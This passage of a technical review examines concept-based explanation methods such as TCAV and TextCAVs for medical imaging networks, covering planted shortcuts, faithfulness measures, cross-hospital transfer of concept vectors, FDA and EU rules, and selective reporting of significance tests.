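Rane and colleagues also analysed two networks whose faults they did not plant. One was trained to identify binge drinkers from brain scans of middle-aged and older adults, and its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the ICON analysis, sex explained the largest share of the network's output, and drinking itself explained almost nothing more. Men in the sample were more likely to binge drink, so this suggested that the network had mostly learned to tell men from women.

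They tested this by training a new network on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so two-thirds of the original network's advantage over guessing had disappeared. This is strong support because it comes from changing the data rather than from a second explanation. A network with a different design also gave sex the largest share. The remaining 3.3 points are a little over two standard errors with about 1,200 people in the test, so the scans may still contain a weak sign of drinking.

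The other network estimated people's age, with an average error of 2.9 years. At the output, ICON attributed 77% of the variance to actual age and less than 1% to the other 30 concepts combined, leaving 22% unexplained. Rane and colleagues conclude that none of the concepts they tested is a substantial shortcut.

For a single output, the share of variance that true age explains is the squared correlation between predicted and true age. The 77% therefore measures how accurately the network predicts age, not how it does so. If the network estimated age partly from a sign of retirement, the regression would attribute most of that contribution to age, because age is entered first.

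Two further tests address this. The first compared the network's error on ordinary samples with its error on samples where a concept was no longer related to age. The error did not differ significantly for any of the six concepts that could be tested this way. The second checked whether predictions still depended on a concept after accounting for age and seven other concepts. They did for three concepts, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

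Employment status had the highest score of any concept when Rane and colleagues decoded concepts separately, so it most needed both checks. But it was one of two concepts they could not include in the error comparison, because the youngest groups contained no retired people. It received only the second test, which found no significant dependence on employment status.

### Measuring whether an explanation is faithful

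Planted artifacts test whether an explanation reveals a particular fault. Another approach asks whether the explanation contains enough information to reproduce what the network does. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, apply it to methods that discover their own concepts and give each one an importance for every class. If such an explanation is faithful, a simple sum should come close to the network's class scores:

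$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}(x)$$

Here $p_{i,k}(x)$ is how strongly image $x$ shows concept $k$ of class $i$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the importance of that concept.

Many earlier studies instead deleted the most important concepts and measured how much the network's performance fell. Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Greying out a region or setting activations to zero can remove other information too, and it produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output may mean little.

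Other tests used explanations with planted errors. An explanation with random concept importances should get a lower faithfulness score than a perfect one, but one existing measure gave both a perfect score because its calculation never uses the importances. Another measure trains an extra network to connect the concepts with the output. This extra network matched the original network's top prediction for 9% of images with a perfect explanation and for 98% with a completely random one.

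Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, passed this check because it uses the importances in its calculation. With random importances, the sum still gave the right top class for 97.5% of images, but its class scores were far from the network's, and the correlation between the two class rankings fell from 1.00 to 0.13. Comparing only the top predictions would have missed most of this error. Using SURF, they find that many visually convincing explanations are not faithful.

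SURF examines only the final layer, so it can't help choose between layers whose explanations conflict. It also can't grade an ordinary TCAV analysis, which ignores the size of each sensitivity and is not designed to reproduce the output. Still, SURF's randomisation check would be useful for any proposed measure of explanation quality, including those in medicine.

In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) audited concept outputs for retinal photographs. They studied MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about a picture. For each of 40 images, they blacked out different combinations of about seven regions and recorded how the systems' responses for "lesion", "blood vessels" and "optic disc" changed. They then trained a separate model to predict these changes from the pattern of blacked-out regions.

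That model explained 85% of the variance in the changes for MedSAM and 51% for the vision-language model. Despite the good fit for MedSAM, the audit of its lesion concept tended to give regions with lesions lower importance than regions without them in all four datasets. The regions may have been too large for small lesions, and blacking out regions is the kind of deletion that Kumar and Ahuja criticise.

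The study's closest equivalent to planting an artifact was adding a date or a hospital logo to the image. An index of 1 means the explanation stayed the same. For MedSAM, the optic disc scored 0.96 to 0.98 with a date, but blood vessels scored only 0.25 to 0.43 with a logo. For the vision-language model, lesions scored at least 0.98 with a date, while the optic disc scored 0.43 to 0.67 across both artifacts. Auditing one concept therefore provides little information about the others.

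The results of Mollapour and colleagues can show that an irrelevant logo disturbs the detection of blood vessels, but not that a diagnosis depends on the vessels or the logo, because they did not test a system that makes diagnoses.

### How often a warning would be right

To use any of these methods as evidence, a developer needs to know how often it flags faulty systems and how often it flags sound ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of systems are faulty, and a test flags 90% of the faulty ones and 40% of the sound ones. Only 20% of the systems it flags would then be faulty.

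| Out of 1,000 systems | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty | 90 | 10 |
| 900 sound | 360 | 540 |

The test flags 450 systems, and 90 of them are faulty, so only one flag in five is correct. If the test flagged 5% of sound systems, two flags in three would be correct.

Experiments with planted errors can make a test look better than this, because they usually include as many faulty networks as sound ones. With equal numbers, 69% of the flags in the example would be correct. The same applies to the score of 0.72 for concept explanations in the study by Cardozo and colleagues. If the classifier were equally accurate for faulty and sound networks, and 10% of networks were faulty, about 22% of its flags would be correct.

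Estimating the two rates also requires many networks. Adebayo and colleagues trained five for each condition. A test that flags 45% of sound networks would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the five it was tried on.

In the invented example, passing the test is more informative than failing it, since only 10 of the 550 unflagged systems are faulty. That low share depends on the 90% detection rate. If the fault involves a concept that nobody thought to name, the scores for the other concepts may be the same in faulty and sound systems. The test would then flag 40% of both, and 10% of the systems that passed would be faulty, the same share as before the test.

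## Comparisons between natural images and clinical data

A claim that findings about TCAV from photographs and synthetic shapes apply to medicine can mean one of three things:

- Method transfer: concept scores computed on clinical images correctly describe a clinical network.
- Settings transfer: the layer, classifier and number of probe images that suit photographs also suit scans.
- Direction transfer: a CAV found with one hospital's images also represents the concept in another hospital's images.

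Each of these can hold without the others. For example, if two hospitals compute their own CAVs, TCAV may work at both even if neither hospital's CAVs would work at the other.

### How clinical images differ from photographs

Clinical signs are subtle and tend to occur together. Some are also common, so random negatives, which Kim and colleagues suggested, work poorly for them, as the low accuracy of the melanoma CAVs showed.

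Expert labels are also scarce, because labelling irregular streaks takes a dermatologist, whereas anyone can download pictures of striped shirts. In the expert-labelled derm7pt collection, Rahman and colleagues had between 142 and 448 images per concept, from which they drew sets of 60. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) instead uses a vision-language model to rate how strongly each image shows each concept, then computes CAVs by regression on those ratings. This saves labelling time, but if the model consistently mistakes hair for streaks, the CAV will reproduce that error.

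A zebra can be anywhere in a photograph, whereas skin-lesion photographs usually have the lesion in the centre. In the melanoma network that Nicolson studied, the CAVs for clinical signs had their largest entries in the centre at every layer. These CAVs may work less well at a clinic that frames its photographs differently.

Scanners and image processing also leave traces in the images. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, trained linear classifiers to tell which of 17 public collections a brain scan came from. Balanced accuracy was between 0.84 and 0.95, compared with 0.06 for guessing. Using only 26 simple image statistics, such as brightness percentiles and sharpness, still gave 0.92. If the positive examples for a concept come mostly from one hospital and the negatives from another, the CAV can easily encode the hospital.

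Many clinical networks, including Nicolson's melanoma network, start from weights trained on ImageNet, so some of their activations may still respond to features of photographs that have no clinical meaning.

### Concept vectors from text

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) provides the most direct comparison of one method on natural and clinical images. The method replaces the probe images with a written description, such as "the heart is enlarged", so experts don't have to label examples.

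The method uses a vision-language model of the CLIP type, which converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers in a shared space, so that a picture and its description end up close together. The network under study has a different space, so the researchers train two linear maps between them. The map $h$ goes from the vision-language model to the network, and $g$ goes back. For an image with activations $u$ in the network and features $z$ in the vision-language model, and a sentence with features $t$, training minimises

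$$\|h(z) - u\|^2 + \|g(u) - z\|^2 + \|h(g(u)) - u\| + \|g(h(z)) - z\| + \|g(h(t)) - t\|$$

The first two terms make each map reproduce the other model's features for the same image. The other three require a vector passed through both maps to return to its starting value. The CAV for a sentence is then $h(t)$.

Training uses sentences only in the last term, because the network under study can't process text. If sentences have a component that images lack, the first two terms don't determine where $h$ maps it, and the last term only ensures that $g$ can map it back. A TextCAV can therefore be wrong even when $h$ and $g$ convert images accurately.

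Nicolson, Gal and Noble apply the method at the penultimate layer, where the sensitivity is the same for every image, so they can rank thousands of sentences for a class without using any images. They use this raw sensitivity instead of a TCAV score, which would collapse to 0 or 1. But Nicolson acknowledges in his thesis that using a single layer contradicts his own advice to test several.

### TextCAVs on ImageNet

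The researchers asked a language model to list things associated with each ImageNet class, then ranked the whole list for a few classes using a standard ResNet-50. The ten highest-ranked concepts always fitted the class. For "bullfrog", they included "green frog", "toad" and "snapping turtle". This shows that the maps link words to the right classes, but it reveals little about why the network recognises bullfrogs, since "frog" is nearly the name of the class.

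A competition to find planted faults provided a harder test, which Nicolson describes in more detail. The organisers altered an ImageNet network so that 16 triggers could cause particular wrong predictions. For example, a fork in the picture could make the network predict "cicada".

For 12 of these faults, the organisers revealed the triggers and then tested how well the explanations conveyed them. Each of 100 online workers saw the five concepts whose sensitivity had increased most compared with a clean network, and chose the trigger from eight options. On average, 29% chose correctly, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. The share ranged from 8% to 74% across faults.

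The other four triggers were secret, but the organisers said which classes they affected. For these, the researchers could try new words whenever something looked odd, and they identified all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Nicolson says they would probably have missed a trigger based on visual style. TextCAVs came third in the competition.

These results suggest that the method is more useful for exploring a network than for producing a finished explanation. They also depended on knowledge of which diagnosis was faulty and on a clean copy of the network for comparison, both of which a hospital buying a diagnostic system would usually lack.

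### TextCAVs on chest X-rays

For the clinical test, Nicolson, Gal and Noble used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise four findings and the absence of any finding. The concepts were 5,000 sentences drawn at random from the reports, and the vision-language model was BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and text.

They then deliberately introduced a flaw into the training data of a second network. One of the findings was atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. They removed every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so all the remaining patients with atelectasis had a device.

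| Result for atelectasis | Standard network | Biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 sentences about support devices | 13 | 44 |
| Top 50 sentences about atelectasis | 28 | 2 |
| AUC on ordinary test images | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The five highest-ranked sentences for the biased network all described tubes, catheters or similar devices. For the other classes, the share of relevant sentences changed by at most ten percentage points. On test images with the same link between devices and atelectasis, the biased network's AUC was 0.81, which suggests that it relied on the devices. However, the standard network might also have scored higher on those images.

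The method clearly transferred well. It also partly addresses a weakness that Adebayo and colleagues found in TCAV, that an analyst has to think of an artifact before testing for it. Radiologists mention support devices in their reports, so nobody had to choose "support device" as a concept. The method would have more trouble with a printed hospital tag or a scanner setting, since radiologists seldom write about those.

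The result for the standard network is harder to interpret. Thirteen of its top 50 sentences for atelectasis also concerned devices. Patients with a collapsed lung often need tubes, so the network may have learned the same shortcut to a lesser degree. Nicolson, Gal and Noble list three possible sources of unexpected sentences: unexpected features the network really uses, errors in the map between the two models, and noise in gradients. Noise seems unlikely at the penultimate layer, where the gradient doesn't vary. To distinguish between the other two, the researchers could edit tubes out of X-rays and check whether the predictions change.

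The test compared only one network of each kind, so it doesn't show how often the method would flag sound networks. The planted fault was also easy to detect, as a separate network identified support devices with an AUC of 0.92. The clinical signs in the melanoma study, by contrast, were so subtle that their CAVs were unreliable. No study appears to have checked concept scores for subtle signs in a network that makes a full diagnosis and whose reliance on those signs is known.

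### Which concepts appear at which layers of a mammography network

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined whether networks that process mammograms represent simple concepts in early layers and complex ones in later layers, as networks trained on photographs do. It compared an EfficientNet-B5 trained on ImageNet with one trained further on mammograms and reports, at one early, one middle and one late layer.

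Their method labels individual neurons instead of computing CAVs. A vision-language model first calculates how well each probe mammogram matches each of 763 concepts. Of these, 369 are mammography concepts that two radiologists helped choose, and the rest are everyday words. Each neuron then gets the concept whose match scores across the images most resemble the neuron's activations. A concept counts as present in a layer if its similarity to a neuron there exceeds a threshold.

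The mammography-trained network contained more concepts of both kinds, and mammography concepts dominated. Descriptions of findings and their interpretation were among its strongest categories at all three layers. In the ImageNet network, mammography categories were strongest at the middle layer, but at the last layer they were mixed with everyday concepts such as "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet". If this result is right, the best layer for clinical concepts depends on the network's training data, and a late layer can be a poor choice in a network trained only on photographs.

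The comparison has a serious weakness because Salahuddin and colleagues labelled the two networks with different models. For the mammography network, they used a vision-language model trained on mammograms. For the ImageNet network, they used an image encoder trained on ImageNet and a text encoder trained on biomedical text, apparently without any training to match the two. They also applied the same threshold to both networks, set by whichever network had the higher average similarity. If the encoders used for the ImageNet network give low similarities, that network will seem to contain few concepts, whatever it has learned.

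In an appendix, Salahuddin and colleagues used an ordinary CLIP model and ImageNet photographs to label both networks, and the ranking reversed. The ImageNet network appeared to contain more concepts, including more mammography concepts. A fairer test would label both networks with the mammography model on the same mammograms.

The labels can also mislead. The top five concepts for one neuron all contained the word "calcification", but a radiologist found only three of them in the images that activated the neuron most. One of the other two was "stable calcification", which nobody can recognise from a single mammogram because it means the calcification has not changed over time. The method may have matched the word "calcification" and ignored the rest of the phrase.

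The mammography network lacked 129 of the 369 mammography concepts. Salahuddin and colleagues removed those that overlapped with concepts the network contained, which left 54. Of these, 24 apply to ultrasound or MRI, so a mammography network would not be expected to encode them. Six concern architectural distortion, a subtle change in the breast's structure that can be a sign of cancer.

Further training on a diagnostic task changed the last layer again. After the network was trained to detect suspicious calcifications, it contained seven concepts for calcification shape instead of four. Most of the new concepts were benign types, and the network lost "amorphous calcification", which can indicate cancer. A layer that suits a concept before such training may therefore not suit it afterwards.

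### Layers, classifiers and probe sizes

In Nicolson's melanoma network, CAV accuracy for dark corners and dark borders fell in the later layers, probably because those layers retain less information about position. This also counts against choosing late layers by default, since an analyst trying to detect a confounder at the edge of the image may do better with an earlier layer.

The other result comes from the network that Rahman and colleagues trained on shuffled diagnoses. At the middle layers, its largest TCAV effect was 65% of the typical value for properly trained networks, but at the last layers it was 90%. The scores at the last layers were therefore less useful for telling a network that had learned something from one that had not. The collapse to 0 or 1 is a likely cause. It also occurs in networks trained on photographs, so this problem is not specific to medicine.

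The effect of the choice of classifier also seems to differ between natural images and clinical data. In *E-TCAV*, the difference of means usually improved agreement between layers on skin lesions but reduced it on ImageNet.

Probe sets of the size commonly used for photographs may be too small for clinical signs. In Nicolson's study, repeated CAVs for the same melanoma sign had an average cosine similarity of only 0.27 to 0.43, although they used the same 70 positive images and differed only in the negatives. For photographs, Wenkmann and Garreau measured how the variance of CAVs falls as the probe set grows, but no study appears to have done this for clinical data.

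One setting, the number of activations used to detect each finding in a CT scan, did carry over between two medical networks. In *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*, Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026) found that on chest scans, ten of the network's 1,152 activations worked as well as all of them. They then used ten in a different network for abdominal scans, without further tuning, and reached an average AUC of 0.84 over 30 findings. Another number might have worked better, and neither network was built for photographs, so this is only limited evidence that settings transfer.

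### Chest X-ray vectors from two collections

Whether a CAV's direction transfers to new data matters when someone reuses the CAV, for instance to check whether a network still responds to the same clinical sign at a second hospital. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (Maksudov, Curran and Mileo, 2025) reports that concept vectors are stable across two large chest X-ray datasets, NIH and CheXpert.

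They computed the vectors in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then restores it. Diagnosis labels stood in for concepts, so the "atelectasis" vector separates X-rays with that label from X-rays without it. Each vector came from 250 images of each kind. These are the cosine similarities for atelectasis, the only label with published similarities:

| Comparison | Single vectors | Averaged vectors |
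|---|---|---|
| NIH with NIH | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| CheXpert with CheXpert | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| NIH with CheXpert | 0.10 | 0.41 |

A similarity of 0.41 is well above the similarities with random vectors, which were close to zero and varied by about 0.03, so the two collections clearly have something in common. But it corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees, which means the vectors point in quite different directions.

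Much of the difference between single vectors is sampling noise. The published means and standard deviations fit a calculation with ten vectors per collection that includes each vector's similarity of 1 with itself. Without those self-comparisons, the figures within a collection would be about 0.18 for NIH and 0.13 for CheXpert, hardly above the 0.10 between collections. Averaging ten such vectors should raise the similarity between collections to about 0.42, close to the reported 0.41. With unlimited averaging, it would approach

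$$\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{0.18 \times 0.13}} \approx 0.65$$

This rough estimate suggests that noise explains only part of the gap and that the directions in the two collections really differ.

The shared part may represent tubes rather than atelectasis, if patients with a collapsed lung tend to have tubes in both collections. The vectors also differed in usefulness. Maksudov and colleagues used them to exaggerate a condition in an X-ray and measured how well the changed area overlapped with the marked abnormality. For an enlarged heart, the overlap (1 is perfect) was 0.36 with the averaged NIH vector and 0.22 with the averaged CheXpert vector.

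### Brain scans from 17 collections

Luu and Tuchinov reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used 4,167 brain scans and eight ways of turning a scan into a list of numbers, mostly existing networks used unchanged. The main task was to recognise the MRI sequence, a scanner setting that determines which tissues look bright. They trained a linear classifier on 16 collections of scans and tested it on the remaining one.

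They also measured whether collections encode the sequence along similar directions. For each sequence $m$ in a collection $d$, they subtracted the collection's centre $c_d$ from the mean activations $\mu_{d,m}$:

$$o_{d,m} = \mu_{d,m} - c_d$$

Direction consistency is the cosine similarity between this offset in the new collection and the average offset in the training collections, averaged over sequences. The results below are averages over the ten collections with more than one sequence:

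| Network | Balanced accuracy within a collection | Balanced accuracy on a new collection | Direction consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalNet | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| BrainIAC (brain scans only) | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| BrainFM (brain scans only) | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| SAM-Med3D (many organs) | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 3DINO (many organs) | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Every network encodes the sequence within a collection, but the classifiers lose much of their accuracy on a new collection. This could happen because the activations have a different mean or because the sequence is encoded along different directions. Suppose that changing from sequence A to sequence B moves the activations along (1, 0) in one collection. If all activations in a second collection are shifted by (5, 5) but the change still follows (1, 0), subtracting each collection's mean solves the problem. Subtracting the mean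 doesn't help if the change follows (0, 1) instead.

Luu and Tuchinov tried this subtraction, and accuracy did not change significantly for any network. Accuracy was higher on collections with more consistent directions (rank correlation 0.60). They conclude that the directions themselves differ between collections. Part of the correlation follows from their definition of consistency, which uses the new collection's labels. However, a consistency measure computed only from the training collections also predicted which networks would do better.

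Four methods of removing information about the source collection, each applied to all eight sets of features, also gave no significant improvement in any of the 32 combinations. This is probably because the differences between collections include the different sequence directions, so erasing the collection information also damages the sequence directions.

The networks trained on many organs did best. Those trained only on brain scans were not significantly better than an untrained network, which had an accuracy of 0.49 on new collections. Preprocessing also affected the results. When Luu and Tuchinov changed only how they scaled brightness for MedicalNet, its accuracy on new collections rose from 0.44 to 0.60 and its direction consistency from 0.21 to 0.37.

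They repeated the test with patients' sex, which is closer to a clinical concept than a scanner setting is. Balanced accuracy on new collections was only 0.51 to 0.69, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Subtracting each collection's mean did help with this label for some features, so part of the failure for those features was due to a constant shift between collections.

### How both results can hold

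The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maksudov and colleagues call a direction stable if it is much more similar across collections than random vectors are. Luu and Tuchinov ask whether a classifier trained on other collections still works, which is a stricter standard, and a direction can easily meet the first without meeting it. 3DINO's direction consistency of 0.45 is about the same as the 0.41 for chest X-rays, yet 3DINO's balanced accuracy fell by 0.25 on new collections. The two consistency figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies processed their activations differently.

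The data also differed. The X-ray study compared two collections of the same kind of image, both with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. The 17 brain collections cover tumours, stroke, multiple sclerosis, dementia and healthy volunteers, so there were more reasons for their directions to differ.

Similar directions also don't prove that a network has learned a clinical concept. In the brain study, the untrained network had the most consistent direction for sex, at 0.65. It can't have learned any anatomy, so the direction probably reflects something simple in the scans, such as head size. The chest X-ray result would therefore be more convincing if it were compared with an untrained autoencoder instead of random vectors.

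Two CAVs whose similarity is well above chance can still give TCAV sensitivities with opposite signs. Suppose the gradient of a class score has a dot product of 1 with one hospital's CAV, $v$, and −0.5 with a perpendicular direction, $u$. A second hospital's CAV with a similarity of 0.41 to $v$ could be $0.41v + 0.91u$. Its sensitivity would be 0.41 − 0.46 = −0.05, so the TCAV score at the penultimate layer would change from 1 to 0, although the network and the concept's name stay the same.

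Chest CT is an intermediate case. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 18 findings and applied these directions to scans from another hospital without refitting. On one test set, directions from the same collection gave an average AUC of 0.80, and directions from the other hospital gave 0.73. The reverse transfer gave 0.69, which they describe as retaining about 86% of the original performance. Since guessing gives 0.5, a fairer figure is 62% of the advantage over guessing. Some of that loss may come from a harder test set, because the AUC of a classifier trained on about 39,000 scans also fell, from 0.83 to 0.71.

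All three studies measure how similar directions are, or how well they detect a label or locate an abnormality. They do not compute how sensitive a diagnosis is to these directions, so they do not directly show whether TCAV scores hold at another hospital. Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the source of the probe images for a network trained on photographs, and the same design would work for clinical images. An analyst would use the same diagnostic network and patients throughout, compute CAVs for the same sign from two hospitals' images, and compare the scores at every layer. No such test appears to exist.

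## What regulators and professional guidance accept as validation evidence

Regulators judge a diagnostic system by how well it does its intended job for its intended patients. Neither US nor EU rules require concept-based explanations, but both allow companies to submit them.

### The three parts of a clinical evaluation

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, divides the evaluation of medical software into three parts, and EU guidance uses much the same division:

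- The link between output and condition. The company needs evidence that what the software reports is connected to a disease. This is hardly in doubt for software that reports "melanoma", but a new risk score based on tissue texture would need studies that relate it to patients' outcomes.
- Technical performance. The software has to turn its input into the correct output, accurately and repeatably.
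- Clinical performance. The output has to serve its purpose with the intended patients and users, in the intended setting.

A concept score is mainly evidence about technical performance. If a melanoma score responds to rulers in the images, the software may fail at a clinic that does not use them. Analyzing a network cannot establish the link between its output and the condition, because that link is a medical fact. At most, a concept score could suggest why a new risk score predicts survival, and researchers would then have to test that idea in patients.

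Concept scores also can't measure clinical performance. If a developer added 10 to the melanoma score of every photograph, the software might classify every harmless lesion as a melanoma. Every TCAV score would stay the same, though, because adding a constant doesn't change any gradient.

### What the FDA asks for

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out what companies should submit for medical devices that use AI. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, then moved it to the top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). No final version appears to have come out by the end of November 2026.

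Even a final version of the guidance would only be a recommendation. Companies may use another approach if it satisfies the law, so the guidance can't require them to provide concept scores.

In its draft guidance, the FDA defines validation as objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. The definition came from a regulation that the FDA planned to replace in February 2026 with an international standard it considers substantially similar. AI researchers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model during training, and the FDA asks companies to avoid that usage in their submissions.

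A concept score would therefore have to show that the device meets some requirement, such as that the diagnosis must not depend on rulers. A requirement that the network use irregular streaks is harder to justify, because a network could diagnose melanoma accurately from other signs.

The FDA describes transparency as making important information accessible and understandable. It recommends that companies explain what the AI does, who will use it and how its output fits into clinical work. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) groups the recommendations into three areas: the model and its logic, the user's experience, and labelling. Concept scores could be part of the information about the model and its logic.

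In the draft, the FDA uses heat maps as an example of a display that users can switch on or off. It asks companies to describe such settings and how they might affect users' decisions. The FDA is therefore treating a heat map as a product feature with possible risks of its own, and a concept score on a doctor's screen would raise the same issue.

The draft also notes that many models rely on correlations that may not correspond to a plausible biological mechanism, which is the problem concept scores are meant to detect. To control bias, the FDA recommends representative data and separate results for different patient groups. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, similarly said that training data must reflect the patients for whom the device is intended.

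If a concept analysis leads a developer to remove rulers from the training images and retrain the network, the analysis is part of development in the FDA's terms. A developer who wants to present concept scores as validation can discuss the plan with the agency first, as the FDA encourages for novel validation methods.

### What EU law asks for

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires companies to show, with clinical evidence, that a device is safe and performs as intended. Software must also work repeatably and reliably. The regulation doesn't mention concept-based explanations. An independent body has to assess most diagnostic software before it can carry the CE mark, which allows its sale in the EU.

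AI software that needs this independent assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires suitable data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and the instructions must, where applicable, describe features that help explain it. The Act recognises explanations in general but doesn't name or require concept scores. It also gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but only for listed uses such as credit scoring and emergency triage, not for medical devices in general.

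These high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which should include medical devices. Until then, companies still have to comply with the Medical Device Regulation.

### Recommendations for computational pathology

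Neither the FDA nor the CE marking rules specify what explainability evidence would be sufficient, according to Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. Companies don't know what to provide, and reviewers don't know what to require. In August 2026, Innani and colleagues tried to fill part of this gap for AI systems that analyse microscope slides. Their review covers more than 100 studies and gives three pieces of advice for TCAV:

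- Test several concept sets at several layers.
- Use held-out concept examples from different hospitals and scanners.
- Include negative-control concepts, which should have no influence on the prediction.

Pen marks on a slide could serve as a negative control for a tumour classifier. If the concept "pen marks" scores as high as "necrosis" (dead tissue), either the network relies on pen marks or the analysis gives high scores to almost anything. In either case, the developer shouldn't present the necrosis score as reassuring.

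These checks are sensible, but Innani and colleagues don't say how many concept sets or layers are enough, or what to conclude when layers disagree. A misleading score could also pass all three checks. For example, a CAV labelled "irregular streaks" might detect streaks of any kind, as may have happened in the melanoma study by Nicolson and colleagues. Its scores could still agree across concept sets, layers and hospitals, and an unrelated negative control wouldn't reveal the problem.

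The recommendations are also expert judgement based on a narrative review, which includes no experiment testing whether scores that pass these checks are more often correct.

Innani and colleagues want explanations to have causal validity, meaning that changing the highlighted feature changes the prediction. They also want causability, meaning that the explanation gives a pathologist a clinically useful understanding, and evidence that explanations hold across hospitals. For high-risk uses, they would require several explanation methods and testing at several sites. They advise reporting a gradient-based method together with one that alters the image, and describing any disagreement between the two. For TCAV, which is gradient-based, this would mean adding an experiment that edits the concept in the image.

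Experts disagree about whether explanations are necessary. Innani and colleagues describe a European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) panel of 37 experts that considered AI tests for predicting a tumour's biological properties. The panel rated reliable reference diagnoses, performance and generalisability as essential, but explainability only as recommended. On this view, a tool that works reproducibly in clinical trials doesn't need an account of every prediction. Innani and colleagues themselves think explanations aren't always required but help to build trust, especially in high-stakes decisions.

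### What external testing measures

Testing a system on another hospital's patients measures generalisability directly. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, did this with two networks trained on the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays. They tested them on images from CheXpert and from MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital system. These are the AUCs for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), with 95% confidence intervals:

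| Test images | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (202 images) | 0.914 (0.809–0.989) | 0.935 (0.872–0.989) |
| MIMIC-CXR (1,816 images) | 0.836 (0.795–0.875) | 0.810 (0.763–0.852) |
| MIMIC-CXR, no other findings (147 images) | 0.769 (0.627–0.888) | 0.793 (0.675–0.898) |

DenseNet-121 performed better than ResNet-50 on CheXpert but worse on MIMIC-CXR as a whole. A hospital that chose between them based on the CheXpert results might therefore buy the worse network for its own patients.

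The reversal is uncertain, because the two networks' intervals overlap in every row. If the errors were independent, the difference of 0.021 on CheXpert would have a standard error of about 0.055. The real standard error is probably smaller, because both networks processed the same images, but Zhang and colleagues give no interval for the difference. The ranking didn't reverse in the smallest group, which includes only 20 cases of pneumothorax. Zhang and colleagues also appear to have trained each network only once, so a different random seed might change the order.

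The fall in accuracy is better established. The study also covered pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and in three of the four combinations of network and condition, the intervals for the two collections don't overlap. Some of the fall may come from the labels, which software assigned for MIMIC-CXR. The CheXpert figures are also probably optimistic, since Zhang and colleagues used the same 202 images to select the best version of each network.

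Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the networks' confidence to match the CheXpert results by dividing each class score by a constant between 0.75 and 0.82. On MIMIC-CXR, this made the networks more confident in their wrong predictions for both conditions. For ResNet-50 and pneumothorax, the average confidence in an error rose from 0.833 to 0.864. TCAV scores would not reveal this problem, because dividing by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of any sensitivity and so would leave every score the same.

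The external test showed that accuracy had fallen, but explanations can still help to find the cause. Heat maps for DenseNet-121 highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of 18 confident, correct detections of pneumothorax, and the pattern looked the same in all eight confident false alarms. Zhang and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that the network learned the usual location of pneumothorax in CheXpert, where doctors often insert catheters on the right side. A CAV for "catheter" could be a next step.

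### How selective reporting produces false findings

If a developer tests 12 concepts at 10 layers and none has any real influence, about six of the 120 tests will pass a 5% significance threshold by chance.

The average is still six if the tests are related, but the false results then tend to come in clusters. One unusual set of concept images might give significant scores at several layers, and a reader could easily mistake the agreement between layers for confirmation.

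Reporting only the best layer for each concept makes the problem worse. If the layers were independent, each concept would have a 40% chance ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) of passing in at least one, so the developer could present about five of the 12 concepts as significant. Trying two classifiers and two sets of negatives would raise the number of tests to 480 and the expected false findings to 24.

The common Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0004 for 120 tests. This isn't enough for TCAV, because the usual significance test treats each repeated CAV as a new observation. A mean score of 0.53 over 500 CAVs, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has a p-value of about 0.0008 and fails. With 1,000 CAVs, the p-value drops to about 0.000002 and the same score passes, although the developer has added no new patients or concept examples. The analysis therefore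 also needs a minimum meaningful score.

For confounders, a stricter threshold has the opposite effect, because the developer hopes that "ruler" will not be significant and the correction makes that more likely. A non-significant score is weak evidence anyway, as the endoscopy study by Storås and colleagues showed for "instrument". The developer should instead have to show that any effect is small. For example, if adding a ruler changes none of 150 diagnoses, the true rate of change is probably below 2%.

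### What a protocol would fix in advance

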